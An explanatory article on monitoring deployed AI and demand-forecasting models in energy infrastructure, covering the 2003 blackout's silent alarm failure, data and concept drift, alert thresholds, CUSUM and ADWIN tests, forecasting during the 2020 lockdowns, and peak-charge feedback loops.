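# Monitoring AI systems after deployment in energy and other critical infrastructure

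## How a deployed AI system can be wrong without anyone noticing

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring an AI system after an organisation has put it to work. It matters most in critical infrastructure, meaning the power grids, hospitals, roads, waterworks and data centres whose failure would endanger the public or stop much of the economy. Operators, the organisations that run this infrastructure, use AI to forecast demand, schedule repairs and adjust equipment, and its outputs can stay wrong for months while every screen looks normal. This problem is older than AI, and a well-documented case from the energy sector involved no AI.

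On 14 August 2003, shortly after 14:14 Eastern Daylight Time, the alarm software in utility FirstEnergy's Ohio control room stopped working. Control-room staff received no warning of the fault and took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was in order. The server that ran the alarms failed at 14:41 and its backup at 14:54. Three 345-kilovolt lines then touched overgrown trees and tripped: Harding-Chamberlin at 15:05, Hanna-Juniper at 15:32 and Star-South Canton at 15:41. Nobody in the control room told the company's IT staff about the alarms until 15:42. A fourth line, Sammis-Star, tripped at 16:05, and within minutes the outage spread across parts of eight US states and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force estimated in its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) that the outage affected 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of load.

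The software that failed in the August 2003 blackout was conventional. Programmers had written it line by line, in four million lines of C code according to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004). *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the North American grid-reliability body NERC, rejected "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and blamed the decisions and omissions of people and organisations, including the failure to trim trees. But the alarm failure does explain why the people in the control room did so little for an hour and a half.

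A silent error is a wrong output that triggers no fault signal and looks like normal operation. At FirstEnergy, the wrong output was an empty alarm list. The detection delay, which is the time between the start of an error and someone recognising it, was nearly 90 minutes.

Machine-learning models are especially prone to silent errors, because a trained model computes an answer for almost any row of numbers of the right length. If a temperature sensor fails in July and the data pipeline fills the gap with a zero, a demand model will still return a figure in megawatts on schedule, but it will be the demand of a freezing day. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports many such cases from seven focus groups with 37 practitioners. One team noticed only "after a few months" that a filter had thrown out a quarter of its data.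 A participant in the same focus group described colleagues as the monitoring tool, because they complain when they see an odd result. Most participants came from banks and online shops, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in power companies, but the mechanism depends little on the industry.

### Where the models are

Operational technology is hardware and software that measures or controls physical equipment, from a pressure sensor to the control system of a dam. Engineers often sort it into the levels of the Purdue Model, with the machinery at the bottom and the business offices at the top. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, describes uses for AI at every level.

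| Level | What stands there | Example of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors and actuators | Sensor readings serve as training data for a predictive model |
| 1, local controllers | Programmable controllers for one process | A small pre-trained model looks for anomalies on the spot |
| 2, local supervision | Control-room systems for one process or line | A model picks out early signs of equipment trouble and alerts staff |
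| 3, site-wide supervision | Data archives and management systems for a site | A model predicts which equipment will need maintenance |
| 4 and 5, business and planning offices | Company networks | A language model or AI agent streamlines office procedures |

Predictive models are most common at the lower levels and language models at the upper ones. The level affects how much time staff have to catch an error. A planner usually sees a maintenance forecast and may notice if it is wrong, but when a model directly influences a controller, a problem can grow before staff know of it. CISA therefore advises caution with such systems. Vendors also now ship some devices with AI built in, which operators cannot monitor if they do not know it is there.

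### How long the truth takes to arrive

Ground truth is the later measurement or finding used to judge a model's output. For a forecast of the next hour's electricity demand, the ground truth is the actual load, which a utility can read off its meters minutes after the hour ends.

Predictions of equipment failure take far longer to check. CISA and its partners describe a fictional plan for a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. If the model predicts that a generator will not fail, nobody can confirm the prediction for 30 days. If it predicts a failure and a crew replaces the suspect part the next day, nobody will learn whether the part would have failed. Similarly, a utility that scores its customers for likely electricity theft and inspects only those with high scores does not learn whether the others are stealing.

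A rough formula shows what this does to detection. Suppose the truth about each case arrives after a lag *L*, that *r* cases a year produce an informative outcome, and that an analyst needs *n* of them to tell a real decline from bad luck. The detection delay is then at least about *L* + *n*/*r*. An hourly demand forecast yields 8,760 outcomes a year, so a few days may be enough. A fleet of 500 transformers of which 1% fail each year yields five failures, and an analyst who wants twenty of them waits four years. (The numbers are only illustrative.)

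One remedy is to withhold action from a small random group and see what happens to it. Some of the teams Leest and colleagues interviewed do this, but others said regulation or business risk ruled it out. Few grid operators are likely to leave suspect transformers in service to collect this data. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists missing ground truth among the main barriers to checking whether a deployed system still works.

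Late or missing ground truth is a bigger problem when there is a feedback loop, where a model's output changes the world or the records later used to evaluate or retrain it. If repair crews look only where a model sends them, and the utility retrains the model on what they find, faults elsewhere never enter the data.

### Three kinds of drift

When engineers cannot yet measure a model's accuracy because the true outcomes arrive late, they watch for drift, which is a change after deployment in the model's inputs or in the relation between inputs and outcomes. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, describes drift as a common proxy for accuracy in this situation. How good a proxy it is depends on which kind of drift has occurred.

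Here *x* stands for the inputs to a model (temperature, hour, day of the week) and *y* for the outcome it predicts. P(*x*) describes how often each input occurs, P(*y*) how often each outcome occurs, and P(*y*|*x*) how likely each outcome is for a given input.

- A change in P(*x*) is data drift. A region whose training records stop at 35 °C has a summer of 40 °C afternoons, and the demand model has to extrapolate.
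- A change in P(*y*) is label drift. A bad production batch raises the share of solar inverters that fail in a year from 1% to 2%, so a model that learned the old rate gives too few warnings.
- A change in P(*y*|*x*) is concept drift. Households put solar panels on their roofs, and the same sunny noon at the same temperature now draws less power from the grid.

The overall frequency of an outcome is a sum over all inputs, P(*y*) = Σ P(*y*|*x*) P(*x*), where P(*x*) is how often an input occurs and P(*y*|*x*) is how likely the outcome is given that input. P(*y*) can therefore change because the inputs changed, because the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, or both.

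The literature uses inconsistent terms for the second kind. Naveed and colleagues use "label drift" for a shift in the model's predictions. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 94 studies, calls that prediction drift and writes it P(*ŷ*), where *ŷ* is the predicted value. The distinction matters because a monitor that tracks *ŷ* instead of *y* can miss major changes in *y*.

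A model that nobody retrains is a fixed function, *ŷ* = *f*(*x*), so if the distribution of its inputs, P(*x*), stays the same, the distribution of its predictions, P(*ŷ*), does too. This is true even under concept drift, when the relationship between inputs and outcomes, P(*y*|*x*), changes. Suppose a model learned that demand is 1,000 megawatts on a sunny noon at 25 °C, and new rooftop panels have since cut the true figure to 900. Every forecast for such a noon is now 100 megawatts too high, but the temperatures and forecasts look the same as last year's, so no comparison with last year's data will reveal the error, however sensitive the test. Operators can find it only by checking forecasts against metered demand, and when that data is slow to arrive, the error can go unnoticed until it does.

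Treating every shift in the data as a failure is also a mistake. Leest and colleagues give the example of an online shop where a sudden drop in visits by younger users sets off a drift alert. An advertising campaign may have temporarily drawn in older shoppers, in which case the operator should wait. A competitor's sale may have changed how young people shop, in which case the model needs retraining. Or a change in the data format may have corrupted the input, in which case the pipeline needs repair. The drift statistic is the same in all three cases, so the operator needs information from outside the model, such as a campaign calendar or an error log, to tell them apart. Averages can also hide a failure confined to one group. A forecast that is accurate for a whole city may be badly off for the one district where most roofs have solar panels.

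### The parts of a monitor

To monitor a model that forecasts demand for every hour of the next day, a utility first logs each input and forecast, with the time and the model's version. It keeps a baseline, which is recorded behaviour from a period that staff believe was normal, such as the forecast errors from the same season last year. It then computes a test statistic from the recent log. This is a single number, such as the average error over a day or the distance between two distributions, and the utility sets a threshold for it. It names a person to receive an alert when the number crosses the threshold. Finally, it decides in advance whether that person will respond by checking the sensors, retraining the model or switching to a fallback. A fallback is the simpler rule, earlier model or human procedure that takes over when staff do not trust the AI system.

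Comparing a system's current data with a baseline is easy, and most of the trouble seems to lie in setting the baseline and responding to anomalies. If a sensor was already faulty when the baseline was recorded, the monitor will treat the fault as normal. Participants in the workshops behind Rao and colleagues' report asked whether anyone had established performance baselines at all, and one found it unclear what the plan was once a monitor had detected an anomaly. Logs also help less when nobody connects them to the data. A practitioner told Leest and colleagues that his company recorded every configuration change but that no one matched those records against sudden shifts in the data. In the same session, a participant described spending two busy weeks tracing a fault back to one such change. Leest and colleagues also cite a survey in which 77% of respondents had either no monitoring tools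 or only custom-built ones. Custom-built tools may work well, so the figure is stronger evidence of the lack of a standard product than of neglect.

An alert can fail because it goes to the wrong people. When FirstEnergy's servers failed in 2003, they automatically paged the IT staff, who began restarting them. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found no indication that the IT staff told the control room, where people were relying on the alarms to run a grid. The Midwest ISO, the regional coordinator for FirstEnergy's area, did receive alarms about tripped breakers, but its staff had to look up which line each breaker belonged to, and they missed the alarms.

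### False alarms against delay

Setting the alarm threshold involves a tradeoff between the detection delay and the false alarm rate, which is how often the alarm goes off when nothing has changed. A lower threshold catches errors earlier but gives staff more false alarms to check.

Raising a monitor's alarm threshold reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real faults. Suppose that hourly forecast errors follow a bell curve around zero, that each hour is independent of the last, and that the monitor raises an alarm whenever a forecast is too high by more than a set number of standard deviations. Chance alone produces about 200 false alarms a year with the threshold at two standard deviations, and about 12 with it at three. If a fault then raises every forecast by one standard deviation, the monitor takes about six hours on average to detect it with the lower threshold and about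 44 hours with the higher one.

Averaging makes this trade-off less severe. The mean of 24 hourly errors varies only about a fifth as much as a single error. A monitor that checks this mean once a day, with a threshold at three standard deviations of the mean, gives a false alarm about once in two years and will nearly always catch the same fault on the first full day. But it can miss short errors, because a single hour that is wrong by five standard deviations barely changes the daily mean. Real forecast errors also come in streaks, so averaging works less well in practice than in this example. It doesn't help where outcomes are rare, as with the transformers.

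False alarms waste time. CISA and its partners warn that they also distract staff and can lead to further human error, and advise operators to compare the number of false positives with the base rate of true positives. If 5 of 1,000 machines are faulty, a detector that finds all 5 but also flags 2% of the healthy ones will produce about 25 alerts, about 20 of them false, and after a few weeks of this, staff stop checking the alerts.

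A team in Leest and colleagues' focus groups reduced alert noise by combining signals, for instance by raising an alert only when missing values in an input and a shift in the predictions occurred together. This is a sensible way to catch broken pipelines, but it can't detect concept drift, where neither signal changes. An operator that used this rule as its only monitor would therefore miss the errors that are hardest to see.

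### Checking that the monitor is running

When a monitor is quiet, all may be well or the monitor may have stopped working. In 2003, nothing in FirstEnergy's control room showed operators which was the case. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force noted that an alarm system can raise an alarm about its own failure, but FirstEnergy's had no such function.

The company's later analysis suggested that the alarm process had stalled while handling a single event, and that new data piled up behind it until the buffers overflowed. When the first server failed, the software moved to the backup with the alarm process still frozen, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. The IT staff finished restarting the main server at 15:08. The startup diagnostics correctly showed that every expected process was running, but the alarms were still frozen. The pens on the control room's paper charts kept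 drawing a straight line at the last valid reading, and the investigators found no sign that anybody noticed.

Most of the underlying measurements were fine, and FirstEnergy's system kept collecting valid data about the grid and passing it to neighbouring organisations. One of them, the utility AEP, telephoned at 14:32, within twenty minutes of the alarm failure, to report that the Star-South Canton line had tripped and reconnected. FirstEnergy's control room had no alarm for the event, so the person on duty dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant.

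A monitor for an AI system can fail in the same way. If the log feed stops, a drift test may keep comparing the same old file with the baseline and correctly find no change. To guard against this, the monitor can send a regular "still running" message to a separate machine, which raises an alarm if the message doesn't arrive. The separation matters because FirstEnergy's backup inherited the fault it was meant to cover. A second check can measure the age of the newest record and flag any reading that has stayed constant for an implausibly long time.

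Neither check proves that a warning would reach anyone. To test that, the operator has to plant a fault, such as a copy of yesterday's inputs with every temperature set to zero, and confirm that the named person gets the alert. The diagnostics at 15:08 tested only whether the processes were running. Someone could have tested whether they worked by calling the control room and asking if a test alarm had come through.

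## Electricity demand forecasts during the 2020 lockdowns and after

Every day, grid operators forecast how much electricity their region will use in each hour or half-hour of the next day. Grids can store little electricity and many power stations take hours to start, so operators must choose a day ahead which stations will run. The forecasting model usually takes in the weather forecast, the calendar and recent demand, and its developers fit it to past records. These records usually cover three to five years, according to *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020). The method works as long as people keep using electricity much as they did in those years.

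Forecasting electricity demand too high or too low costs money. *Power forecasters struggle to find grid's 'new normal'* (Tomich, 2020) describes the effects at MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States. If the forecast is too high, MISO starts power stations it doesn't need and has to cover their costs, which it spreads across its region. If the forecast is too low, staff may have to find more generation quickly to keep the grid stable.

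Meter readings soon show whether a forecast was right, but an error can go unnoticed for months if it is small or affects only a few hours of the day.

### How far the forecasts missed

In France, a demand forecasting model of the type that the electricity company EDF relies on had an average error of 1.39% between September 2019 and mid-March 2020, which rose to 4.83% in the first month of lockdown. EDF's experts had to correct such forecasts by hand.

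National Grid ESO, which then ran Great Britain's grid, did better in the first weeks. Before the lockdown began on 23 March, government and industry asked it for a revised summer forecast. Its staff took the known shares of demand from homes, businesses and factories, estimated how each would change, and compared the results with other European countries. They concluded that demand might fall to 80% of normal, as National Grid ESO's *ESO Forward Plan 2020-21 Quarterly Reporting* (2020) explains.

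| Month in 2020 | Average day-ahead error | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| April | 598 MW | 654 MW |
| May | 535 MW | 546 MW |
| June | Target missed | 491 MW |
| August | 510 MW | 447 MW |
| October | 547.5 MW | 562 MW |

The April error and the benchmarks come from National Grid ESO's *ESO Forward Plan 2020-21 Monthly Reporting* (2020), the May error from its report for the following month, and the October error from its *ESO October 2020 Monthly Reporting* (2020). The company met its benchmark while lockdown rules were strictest and missed it in June and August, after the government had loosened them. According to the trade site Current±, in *National Grid ESO fails to hit benchmarks as COVID-19 and extreme weather impact August*, the August benchmark was the hardest of the year to meet because demand in the three previous Augusts had been easy to forecast.

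April's forecast error of 598 MW was below the benchmark in megawatts but probably above it relative to demand. Demand was a fifth below normal, so a forecast with the same percentage error as the benchmark would have missed by about 520 MW. Balancing the grid cost £122 million that month against a benchmark of £67 million, mostly because very low demand is hard to manage even when the forecast is right.

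A University of Edinburgh study, *Impact of the COVID-19 Lockdown on the Electricity System of Great Britain* (2021), found that a day-ahead forecast was more accurate in the first days of lockdown than on the same weekdays in early March. The authors suggest that demand had become smoother and so easier to predict. But they compared only three days with three others, and they doubt that the lockdown was the sole cause. The volume of last-minute corrections to supply and demand also grew sharply, and they took this as a sign that forecasts for the next hour or so had become slightly worse.

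In the United States, grid operators mostly forecast too much demand during the 2020 lockdowns. Invenia's *Impacts of statewide lockdowns on the United States power grid* (2020) found that MISO, PJM (which covers 13 states from the Midwest to the Atlantic) and New York's NYISO had their largest over-forecasts at 6 a.m., because their models still included the usual demand from people getting up and leaving for work. At the Southwest Power Pool, demand stayed near normal until late April, after which the forecasts were too high at every hour.

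### A French test of adaptive forecasts

Obst and colleagues, all at EDF, asked how quickly a model could adjust to the lockdown without new kinds of data. They used half-hourly French demand from January 2012 to 7 June 2020 and fitted their models to the data from before September 2019. They gave the models actual temperatures instead of the weather forecasts an operator would have, so the models' errors are somewhat smaller than an operator's would be.

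Their starting point was a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input:

*y* = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + ε

Here *y* is demand, each *f* is a smooth curve fitted to past data (for instance, demand against temperature), β₀ is a constant and ε is the remaining error. The inputs include demand from the day before and the week before. The researchers fitted 48 such models, one for each half-hour of the day.

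One way to adapt the model is a Kalman filter. The researchers kept the curves fixed and gave each a multiplier θ that could change from day to day. After each day, the filter corrects the multipliers in proportion to the latest error. For a single curve the rule is

new θ = old θ + *G* × (actual demand − forecast), with *G* = *P f* / (*P f*² + σ²)

where *f* is the curve's current value, *P* is the uncertainty about θ, and σ² is the variance of ordinary forecast noise. When *P* is small, the filter treats most errors as noise and hardly moves. The researchers therefore also tested a version in which they raised *P* sharply at the start of the lockdown. If *f* and σ² are both 1, raising *P* from 0.01 to 1.01 raises *G* from about 0.01 to 0.5, so the filter corrects for half of the next day's error instead of a hundredth of it.

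The second method was fine-tuning. Each day the researchers started from the old model's coefficients and took small steps, usually 50 to 100, towards values that fitted the lockdown data better. Stopping early kept most of what the model had learned from seven years of records, which a few weeks of new data could not replace.

| Method | Before lockdown | 16 March–15 April | 16 April–7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
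| Original model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter, uncertainty raised at lockdown | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Fine-tuning | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Correction from Italian data only | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Weighted mix of models | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The best single method removed a little under half of the error in the first month, leaving the error at about twice its normal level. Much of that gain depended on someone giving the filter the lockdown's start date. Without it, the filter's error was 3.66%. With some hindsight, the researchers dated the lockdown from 16 March, the day before its official start, because people had already changed their behaviour.

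Italy locked down a week before France, so the researchers measured how Italian demand had changed and applied the same change to their French forecasts. On 16 and 17 March, this correction cut the root mean square error from 3,005 MW to 1,984 MW. But Italian consumption later recovered faster than French consumption, and by May the correction was making the forecasts worse. The weighted mix avoided this by shifting weight towards whichever models had recently helped. In the first month, even a crude model that treated every day as a Saturday improved the mix, because its forecasts, though poor by themselves, were too low when the others were too high.

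### Drift too slow to notice

The lockdown was the obvious cause of the jump in forecast errors in France, so nobody needed a statistical test to explain it. Rooftop solar panels, the earlier example of concept drift, change demand only slightly each month, and operators usually cannot see how much power they generate. Invenia attributed much of the fall in California's daytime demand in April 2020 to these panels and less of it to the lockdown. Anyone who attributed the whole fall to the lockdown would have expected demand to recover when people returned to work.

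Opposing trends in demand can also cancel out. CAISO's *2020 Summer Loads and Resources Assessment* (2020), from California's grid operator, forecast a summer peak 0.2% above the previous year's. Modest economic growth was pushing demand up while rooftop solar and energy efficiency pushed it down. A model can predict the total correctly even when its estimates of the individual trends are wrong, but it fails when one of those trends speeds up or slows down. Chris Pilong, PJM's director of operations planning, told Tomich that "all we see is the net difference" as people move from offices to their homes.

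Errors can also build up slowly in forecasts made years ahead. The Panel of Technical Experts, which reviews Britain's plans for buying generating capacity, had found a systematic bias towards over-forecasting demand in 2019, according to its *Report on 2020 Electricity Capacity Report* (2020). National Grid ESO had fixed the bias to the panel's satisfaction by the time of the 2020 report, but the panel still complained about missing data on small generators connected to local networks.

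Data centres are now raising demand. A new 100 MW site adds only 0.2% to demand on a 50,000 MW grid, well within normal forecast error, but it may double the load at its local substation. Grid operators with many such sites have started to forecast them separately. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), by the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes a tool that predicts the consumption of large flexible loads, including cryptocurrency mines and some data centres, from two hours to a week ahead. ERCOT adds that staff have to keep tuning machine-learning models because the grid sometimes changes very fast. Detailed records of how such sites behave, covered in a later section, help staff do this. Forecasting is also harder when customers cut their use in response to a forecast.

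An acceptable average error can hide a growing bias at particular hours. For example, a utility with an average demand of 10,000 MW might have forecasts that miss by 150 MW on average at every hour and are too high as often as they are too low. Suppose new rooftop panels then make the forecasts for the four hours around noon too high by 188 MW on average, which is one standard deviation of the error if errors follow a bell curve. The noon forecast would then be too high on about five days out of six. The average miss in those four hours would rise to about 219 MW, but the average over the whole day would rise only from 150 to 162 MW, or from 1.50% to 1.62% of demand. A manager who reads the monthly average would probably attribute this increase to the weather.

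To find this bias, staff have to track the signed error for each hour separately. A daily sum of signed errors can hide it, because if the forecast is 300 MW too high at noon and 300 MW too low in the evening, the two errors add up to zero.

### Ways to detect a change

The simplest test sets a fixed limit on single errors, as in the earlier example of hourly forecasts. Here *z* is the day's error, measured in standard deviations from the baseline mean, and the alarm goes off if *z* is above 3 or below −3. This test ignores how often small errors recur, so it would not react to twenty days in a row at *z* = 1.5, even though such a run would be almost impossible by chance.

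CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, was the answer of the British statistician E. S. Page in 1954. It adds up small errors until they become too many to be luck:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *k*)

*S*ₜ is the running total on day *t*, and *k* is an allowance that the test subtracts every day. The total cannot go below zero, and the test raises an alarm when it passes a threshold *h*. A second total, with the sign of *z* reversed, detects forecast errors in the other direction. With *k* = 0.5, the total tends to fall by half a unit a day when nothing is wrong. After a shift of one standard deviation, it tends to rise by half a unit a day, so it reaches a threshold of 5 in about ten days.

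For example, suppose the daily values of *z* are 1.2, 0.4, 1.6, 0.9, 2.1, 1.0, 1.1 and 0.8. The running total is then 0.7, 0.6, 1.7, 2.1, 3.7, 4.2, 4.8 and 5.1. The alarm sounds on the eighth day, even though the largest single error, 2.1, is well below the limit of 3.

The table shows the average number of days until an alarm for both tests, with CUSUM running in both directions at *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5. The figures are standard results for daily errors that are independent and normally distributed. The first row gives the average time between false alarms.

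| Shift in the errors | Three-sigma limit | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 370 days | 465 days |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 155 days | 38 days |
| 1 standard deviation | 44 days | 10 days |
| 2 standard deviations | 6 days | 4 days |
| 3 standard deviations | 2 days | 2.6 days |

CUSUM detects a one-standard-deviation shift four times as fast as the other test, with fewer false alarms, and is slower only when the shift is very large. On the first two days of the French lockdown, the original model's typical error was about 2.8 times its usual size. Either test would probably have detected a lasting shift of that size within about three days.

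CUSUM depends on a fixed baseline. If solar panels add one standard deviation of bias over a year and the team recalculates its baseline every month, the bias grows by less than a tenth of a standard deviation between recalculations, and the test will almost never detect it. CUSUM may also miss a brief error that reverses before the running total reaches the threshold.

ADWIN, for adaptive windowing, does without a fixed baseline. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published it in 2007. It keeps a window of recent errors, splits it at many points into an older and a newer part, and compares their averages. If the averages differ too much, it signals a change and discards the older part. In the original version, with errors scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the difference must exceed

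√( ½ × (1/*n*₀ + 1/*n*₁) × ln(4*n*/δ) )

where *n*₀ and *n*₁ are the numbers of errors in the older and newer parts, *n* is their sum, and δ is the chance of a false signal that the team accepts. The window grows while conditions are stable and shrinks after a change, so nobody has to choose its length.

This caution makes ADWIN slow on daily data. If errors average 1.4% for 100 days and then 4.8% from then on, the rise is as large as the one in the French lockdown. With errors scaled so that 10% counts as 1, and with δ set to 0.05, ADWIN needs about 70 days to confirm that change. A version that uses the observed variance is faster but would still take weeks. Half-hourly errors supply 48 times as much data, but errors in neighbouring half-hours tend to be correlated, which breaks the formula's assumption of independence. ADWIN also discards the old data after each change, so a drift that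 comes in several steps can move the window's average far from its starting value. Staff have to keep the averages of the discarded data to see the total change.

Tests that use only a model's inputs do not need measured demand, so they can run before the forecast day. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, for instance, can compare temperatures in the baseline and recent periods. For each temperature, it calculates the share of days in each period that were colder, then finds the largest gap between the two shares. With 30 days in each period, a gap above about 0.35 is unlikely to be due to chance. A shift of one standard deviation produces a gap of 0.38, so a month of data is barely enough to detect it.

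An input test is good at detecting a dead temperature sensor. It would have missed the lockdown if it had checked only temperature and calendar data, because both were normal in March 2020. The French model also uses demand from the previous day and week, and a test on those inputs might have detected the fall in demand, but an unusually mild spell lowers them too. The baseline has to come from the same season, because a test that compares April with January will trigger an alert every year.

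### A thousand substations

One false alarm in 465 days is manageable, but a utility that runs the same CUSUM on 1,000 substations will get about two a day, or 785 a year. If the utility tracks each hour of the day separately to find the noon bias, it will have 24,000 pairs of totals and about 52 false alarms a day.

As the threshold *h* rises, the time between false alarms grows roughly exponentially, while the detection delay grows only in proportion to *h*. With *h* at about 7.7, the 1,000 substations together give one false alarm a week, and the test finds a shift of one standard deviation in about 16 days. The six extra days are acceptable for most slow drifts because there are so many fewer false alarms.

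Daily errors come in streaks, for instance during a heatwave or a school holiday, but all of the above assumes they are independent. Obst and colleagues found this pattern in their own forecast errors, and correcting for it cut the original model's error in the first month of lockdown from 4.83% to 4.28%.

If errors on consecutive days have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their sum over a long period is three times what it would be if they were independent. Chance runs of bad days then push CUSUM over its threshold much more often. By a rough calculation, with *h* back at 5, each substation produces a false alarm about every two months instead of every 15 months, and 1,000 substations produce 15 to 20 a day. Many will come on the same day, because neighbouring substations have the same heatwaves. The three-sigma limit is less affected, because the share of days beyond it stays the same,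 although those days bunch together.

A team can remove the correlation by predicting each day's error from the previous day's and running CUSUM on the remainder. This restores the false alarm rate but weakens the signal, because the prediction absorbs part of any lasting shift. With a correlation of 0.5, a shift of one standard deviation in the original errors becomes about 0.58 standard deviations in the remainder, and CUSUM takes about four weeks to detect it. Detection within ten days is therefore unrealistic for most real demand forecasts. A safer way to set the threshold is to run the test on a few years of the utility's own past errors and count the alarms.

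### When retraining hides the fault

Some forecasters might reply that none of this is necessary if the model keeps learning. Sean Kelly, chief executive of the forecasting company Amperon, told Utility Dive that its short-term modelling "runs every hour and continuously retrains." Rob Allerman of Enverus, which also sells forecasts, told Tomich in April 2020 that if his model predicts 50,000 MW for 8 a.m. and the load is 45,000 MW, it lowers the next forecast and keeps adjusting over the following days.

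The French results support this reply up to a point. Adaptive methods beat the original model throughout the lockdown, and the ordinary Kalman filter was also slightly better beforehand. An operator that didn't update its model in 2020 would have wasted a lot of money. But retraining adjusts a model only to changes that have already happened. In April 2020, MISO's J.T. Smith was already worried that forecasts adjusted to falling demand would be too low once demand recovered, when an error would threaten reliability as well as raise costs.

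The more serious problem is that retraining treats every measurement as accurate. The Kalman filter updates its estimates using the difference between recorded and forecast demand, which looks the same whether people have used less electricity or the meter has started to read low.

Suppose the meter at one substation starts to read 5 MW too low, and 5 MW is also one standard deviation of the forecast error there. The model corrects its forecast by a tenth of each day's error, so it absorbs about half of the fault after a week and nearly all of it after a month. The measured error is then back to normal, but the forecast and the meter are both 5 MW below the real load. CUSUM is unlikely to catch this. Without adaptation, its total would climb by half a standard deviation a day. With adaptation, the measured error shrinks each day, so the total peaks at about 1.7 on average, far short of the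 threshold of 5. If a faulty software update did the same to 200 substations, the utility would be planning for 1,000 MW less than its customers were using.

Bad data can persist for a long time in a real grid. The grid operator ERCOT reports that most anomalies in its market prices came from erroneous data fed into the program that sets power stations' output. ERCOT has a team devoted to checking the data, but its existing rule-based checks are slow and error-prone, and some problems could go undetected for more than six months. It does not say that any demand model was retrained on the faulty data.

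Retraining on correct measurements can also make a model less accurate. In May 2020, National Grid ESO recorded errors of 15% to 40% in some of its wind forecasts, even though the wind was much as expected, because wind farms with certain contracts had switched off when prices went negative. If a team retrained the model on those days without marking them, the model would learn that strong wind sometimes produces little power.

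An operator can guard against this by keeping an old model that it never retrains. NYISO (2020) did so to measure the effects of the pandemic. Its staff took models fitted only through February, fed in the actual weather of later days, and compared the results with actual demand. CAISO (2020) used a similar method, called a backcast, to separate the effect of California's stay-at-home order from errors in the weather forecast. Because the old model never adapts, a broken meter causes a persistent gap between its forecasts and metered demand. The operator can run CUSUM on that gap while using the retrained model for daily forecasts.

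A frozen model slowly goes out of date. NYISO noted that its February models did not reflect how demand had most recently responded to weather. After a few years of new solar panels, the gap between a frozen model's forecasts and metered demand would be large even with perfect meters. The gap also can't show whether customers or meters have changed. To find out which, staff need a second measurement, such as the reading from the meter on the line that feeds the substation, which should match the total of the outgoing lines plus a small loss. A retraining program can run this comparison automatically and leave out any substation that fails until someone has checked it.

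It is also useful to record the corrections, because they can help distinguish a change in demand from a faulty meter. Obst and colleagues found that fine-tuning had mostly changed their model's weights on the previous day's and previous week's demand. The weight for Mondays had fallen most and the one for Saturdays had risen, which made sense in a country where every day had come to resemble a Saturday. A meter that reads low would have affected both days in the same way.

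## Peak-demand forecasts that change the demand they predict

Some large electricity customers check the grid operator's demand forecast and cut their use when the forecast is high, because their bills depend on how much they use during the system's few hours of highest demand. Demand is then lower than forecast. Because of this feedback loop, forecast error alone no longer shows how good the forecasting model is.

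### How the charges work

In Texas, the charge pays for transmission lines. The grid operator ERCOT finds the 15-minute interval with the highest demand in each of June, July, August and September. These are the four coincident peaks, or 4CP. A large customer's average use in those four intervals sets its share of the cost for the following year, so a factory that shuts down during the right hour in each of those months can avoid most of the charge.

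Ontario has a similar rule, the Industrial Conservation Initiative. It applies to the Global Adjustment, a charge for power-station and conservation costs that market prices don't cover. A participant pays according to its share of Ontario's demand during the year's top five peak hours, each on a different day. The year starts on 1 May. A plant that draws 20 MW when the province draws 20,000 MW has a share of 0.1%. If it cuts its use to 10 MW in those five hours, it roughly halves its Global Adjustment for a year.

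Nobody knows for certain which hours will count until the period is over. So participants usually respond on more than five days, according to the *2026 APO Demand Forecast Methodology* from IESO, Ontario's grid operator. To help them, IESO posts the ten highest peaks so far on its website, with forecasts for the hours and days ahead.

Texas customers have less information because ERCOT cannot report the final 4CP load in real time, as the data company Grid Status explains in *ERCOT's 4CP Summer Demand Roller Coaster Takes Off as Storage Flips Outcomes* (2025). Battery charging makes the live demand figure differ from the estimated 4CP load, so the highest live figure may not mark the peak used to calculate the bill.

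### The size of the response

IESO's *Industrial Conservation Initiative Update* (2022) put the response at 1,200 MW during periods of high demand in 2021. Enel X, which sells energy services to large customers, cites an earlier IESO estimate of 1,400 MW as of 2017, or about 5% of peak demand. Enel X also claims that IESO's model missed two of the top five peaks in one summer, but it sells help with peaks and so has an interest in making them look hard to predict.

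IESO forecasts customers' response to the charge separately from the rest of demand. For its long-term forecast, it takes the largest response observed in any single hour of the latest base period. It then applies a response to the 15 days with the highest forecast peaks, scaled to each day's demand. IESO's *Demand Forecast Module* adds an adjustment for flatter demand on peak days. For example, if customers cut their use only around 5 p.m., the highest demand may move to 7 p.m., so customers who want to avoid the charge have to cut for longer.

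The consultants Charles River Associates told the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, that the 4CP charge drives most demand response in the state but does not match the highest peaks in net load, which is demand minus wind and solar output (ERCOT, *Strategic Discussion on Resource Adequacy and the Role of Demand Response*, 2026). A factory may therefore cut its use on a sunny afternoon but be running again in the evening, when solar output is gone and the grid needs the relief more.

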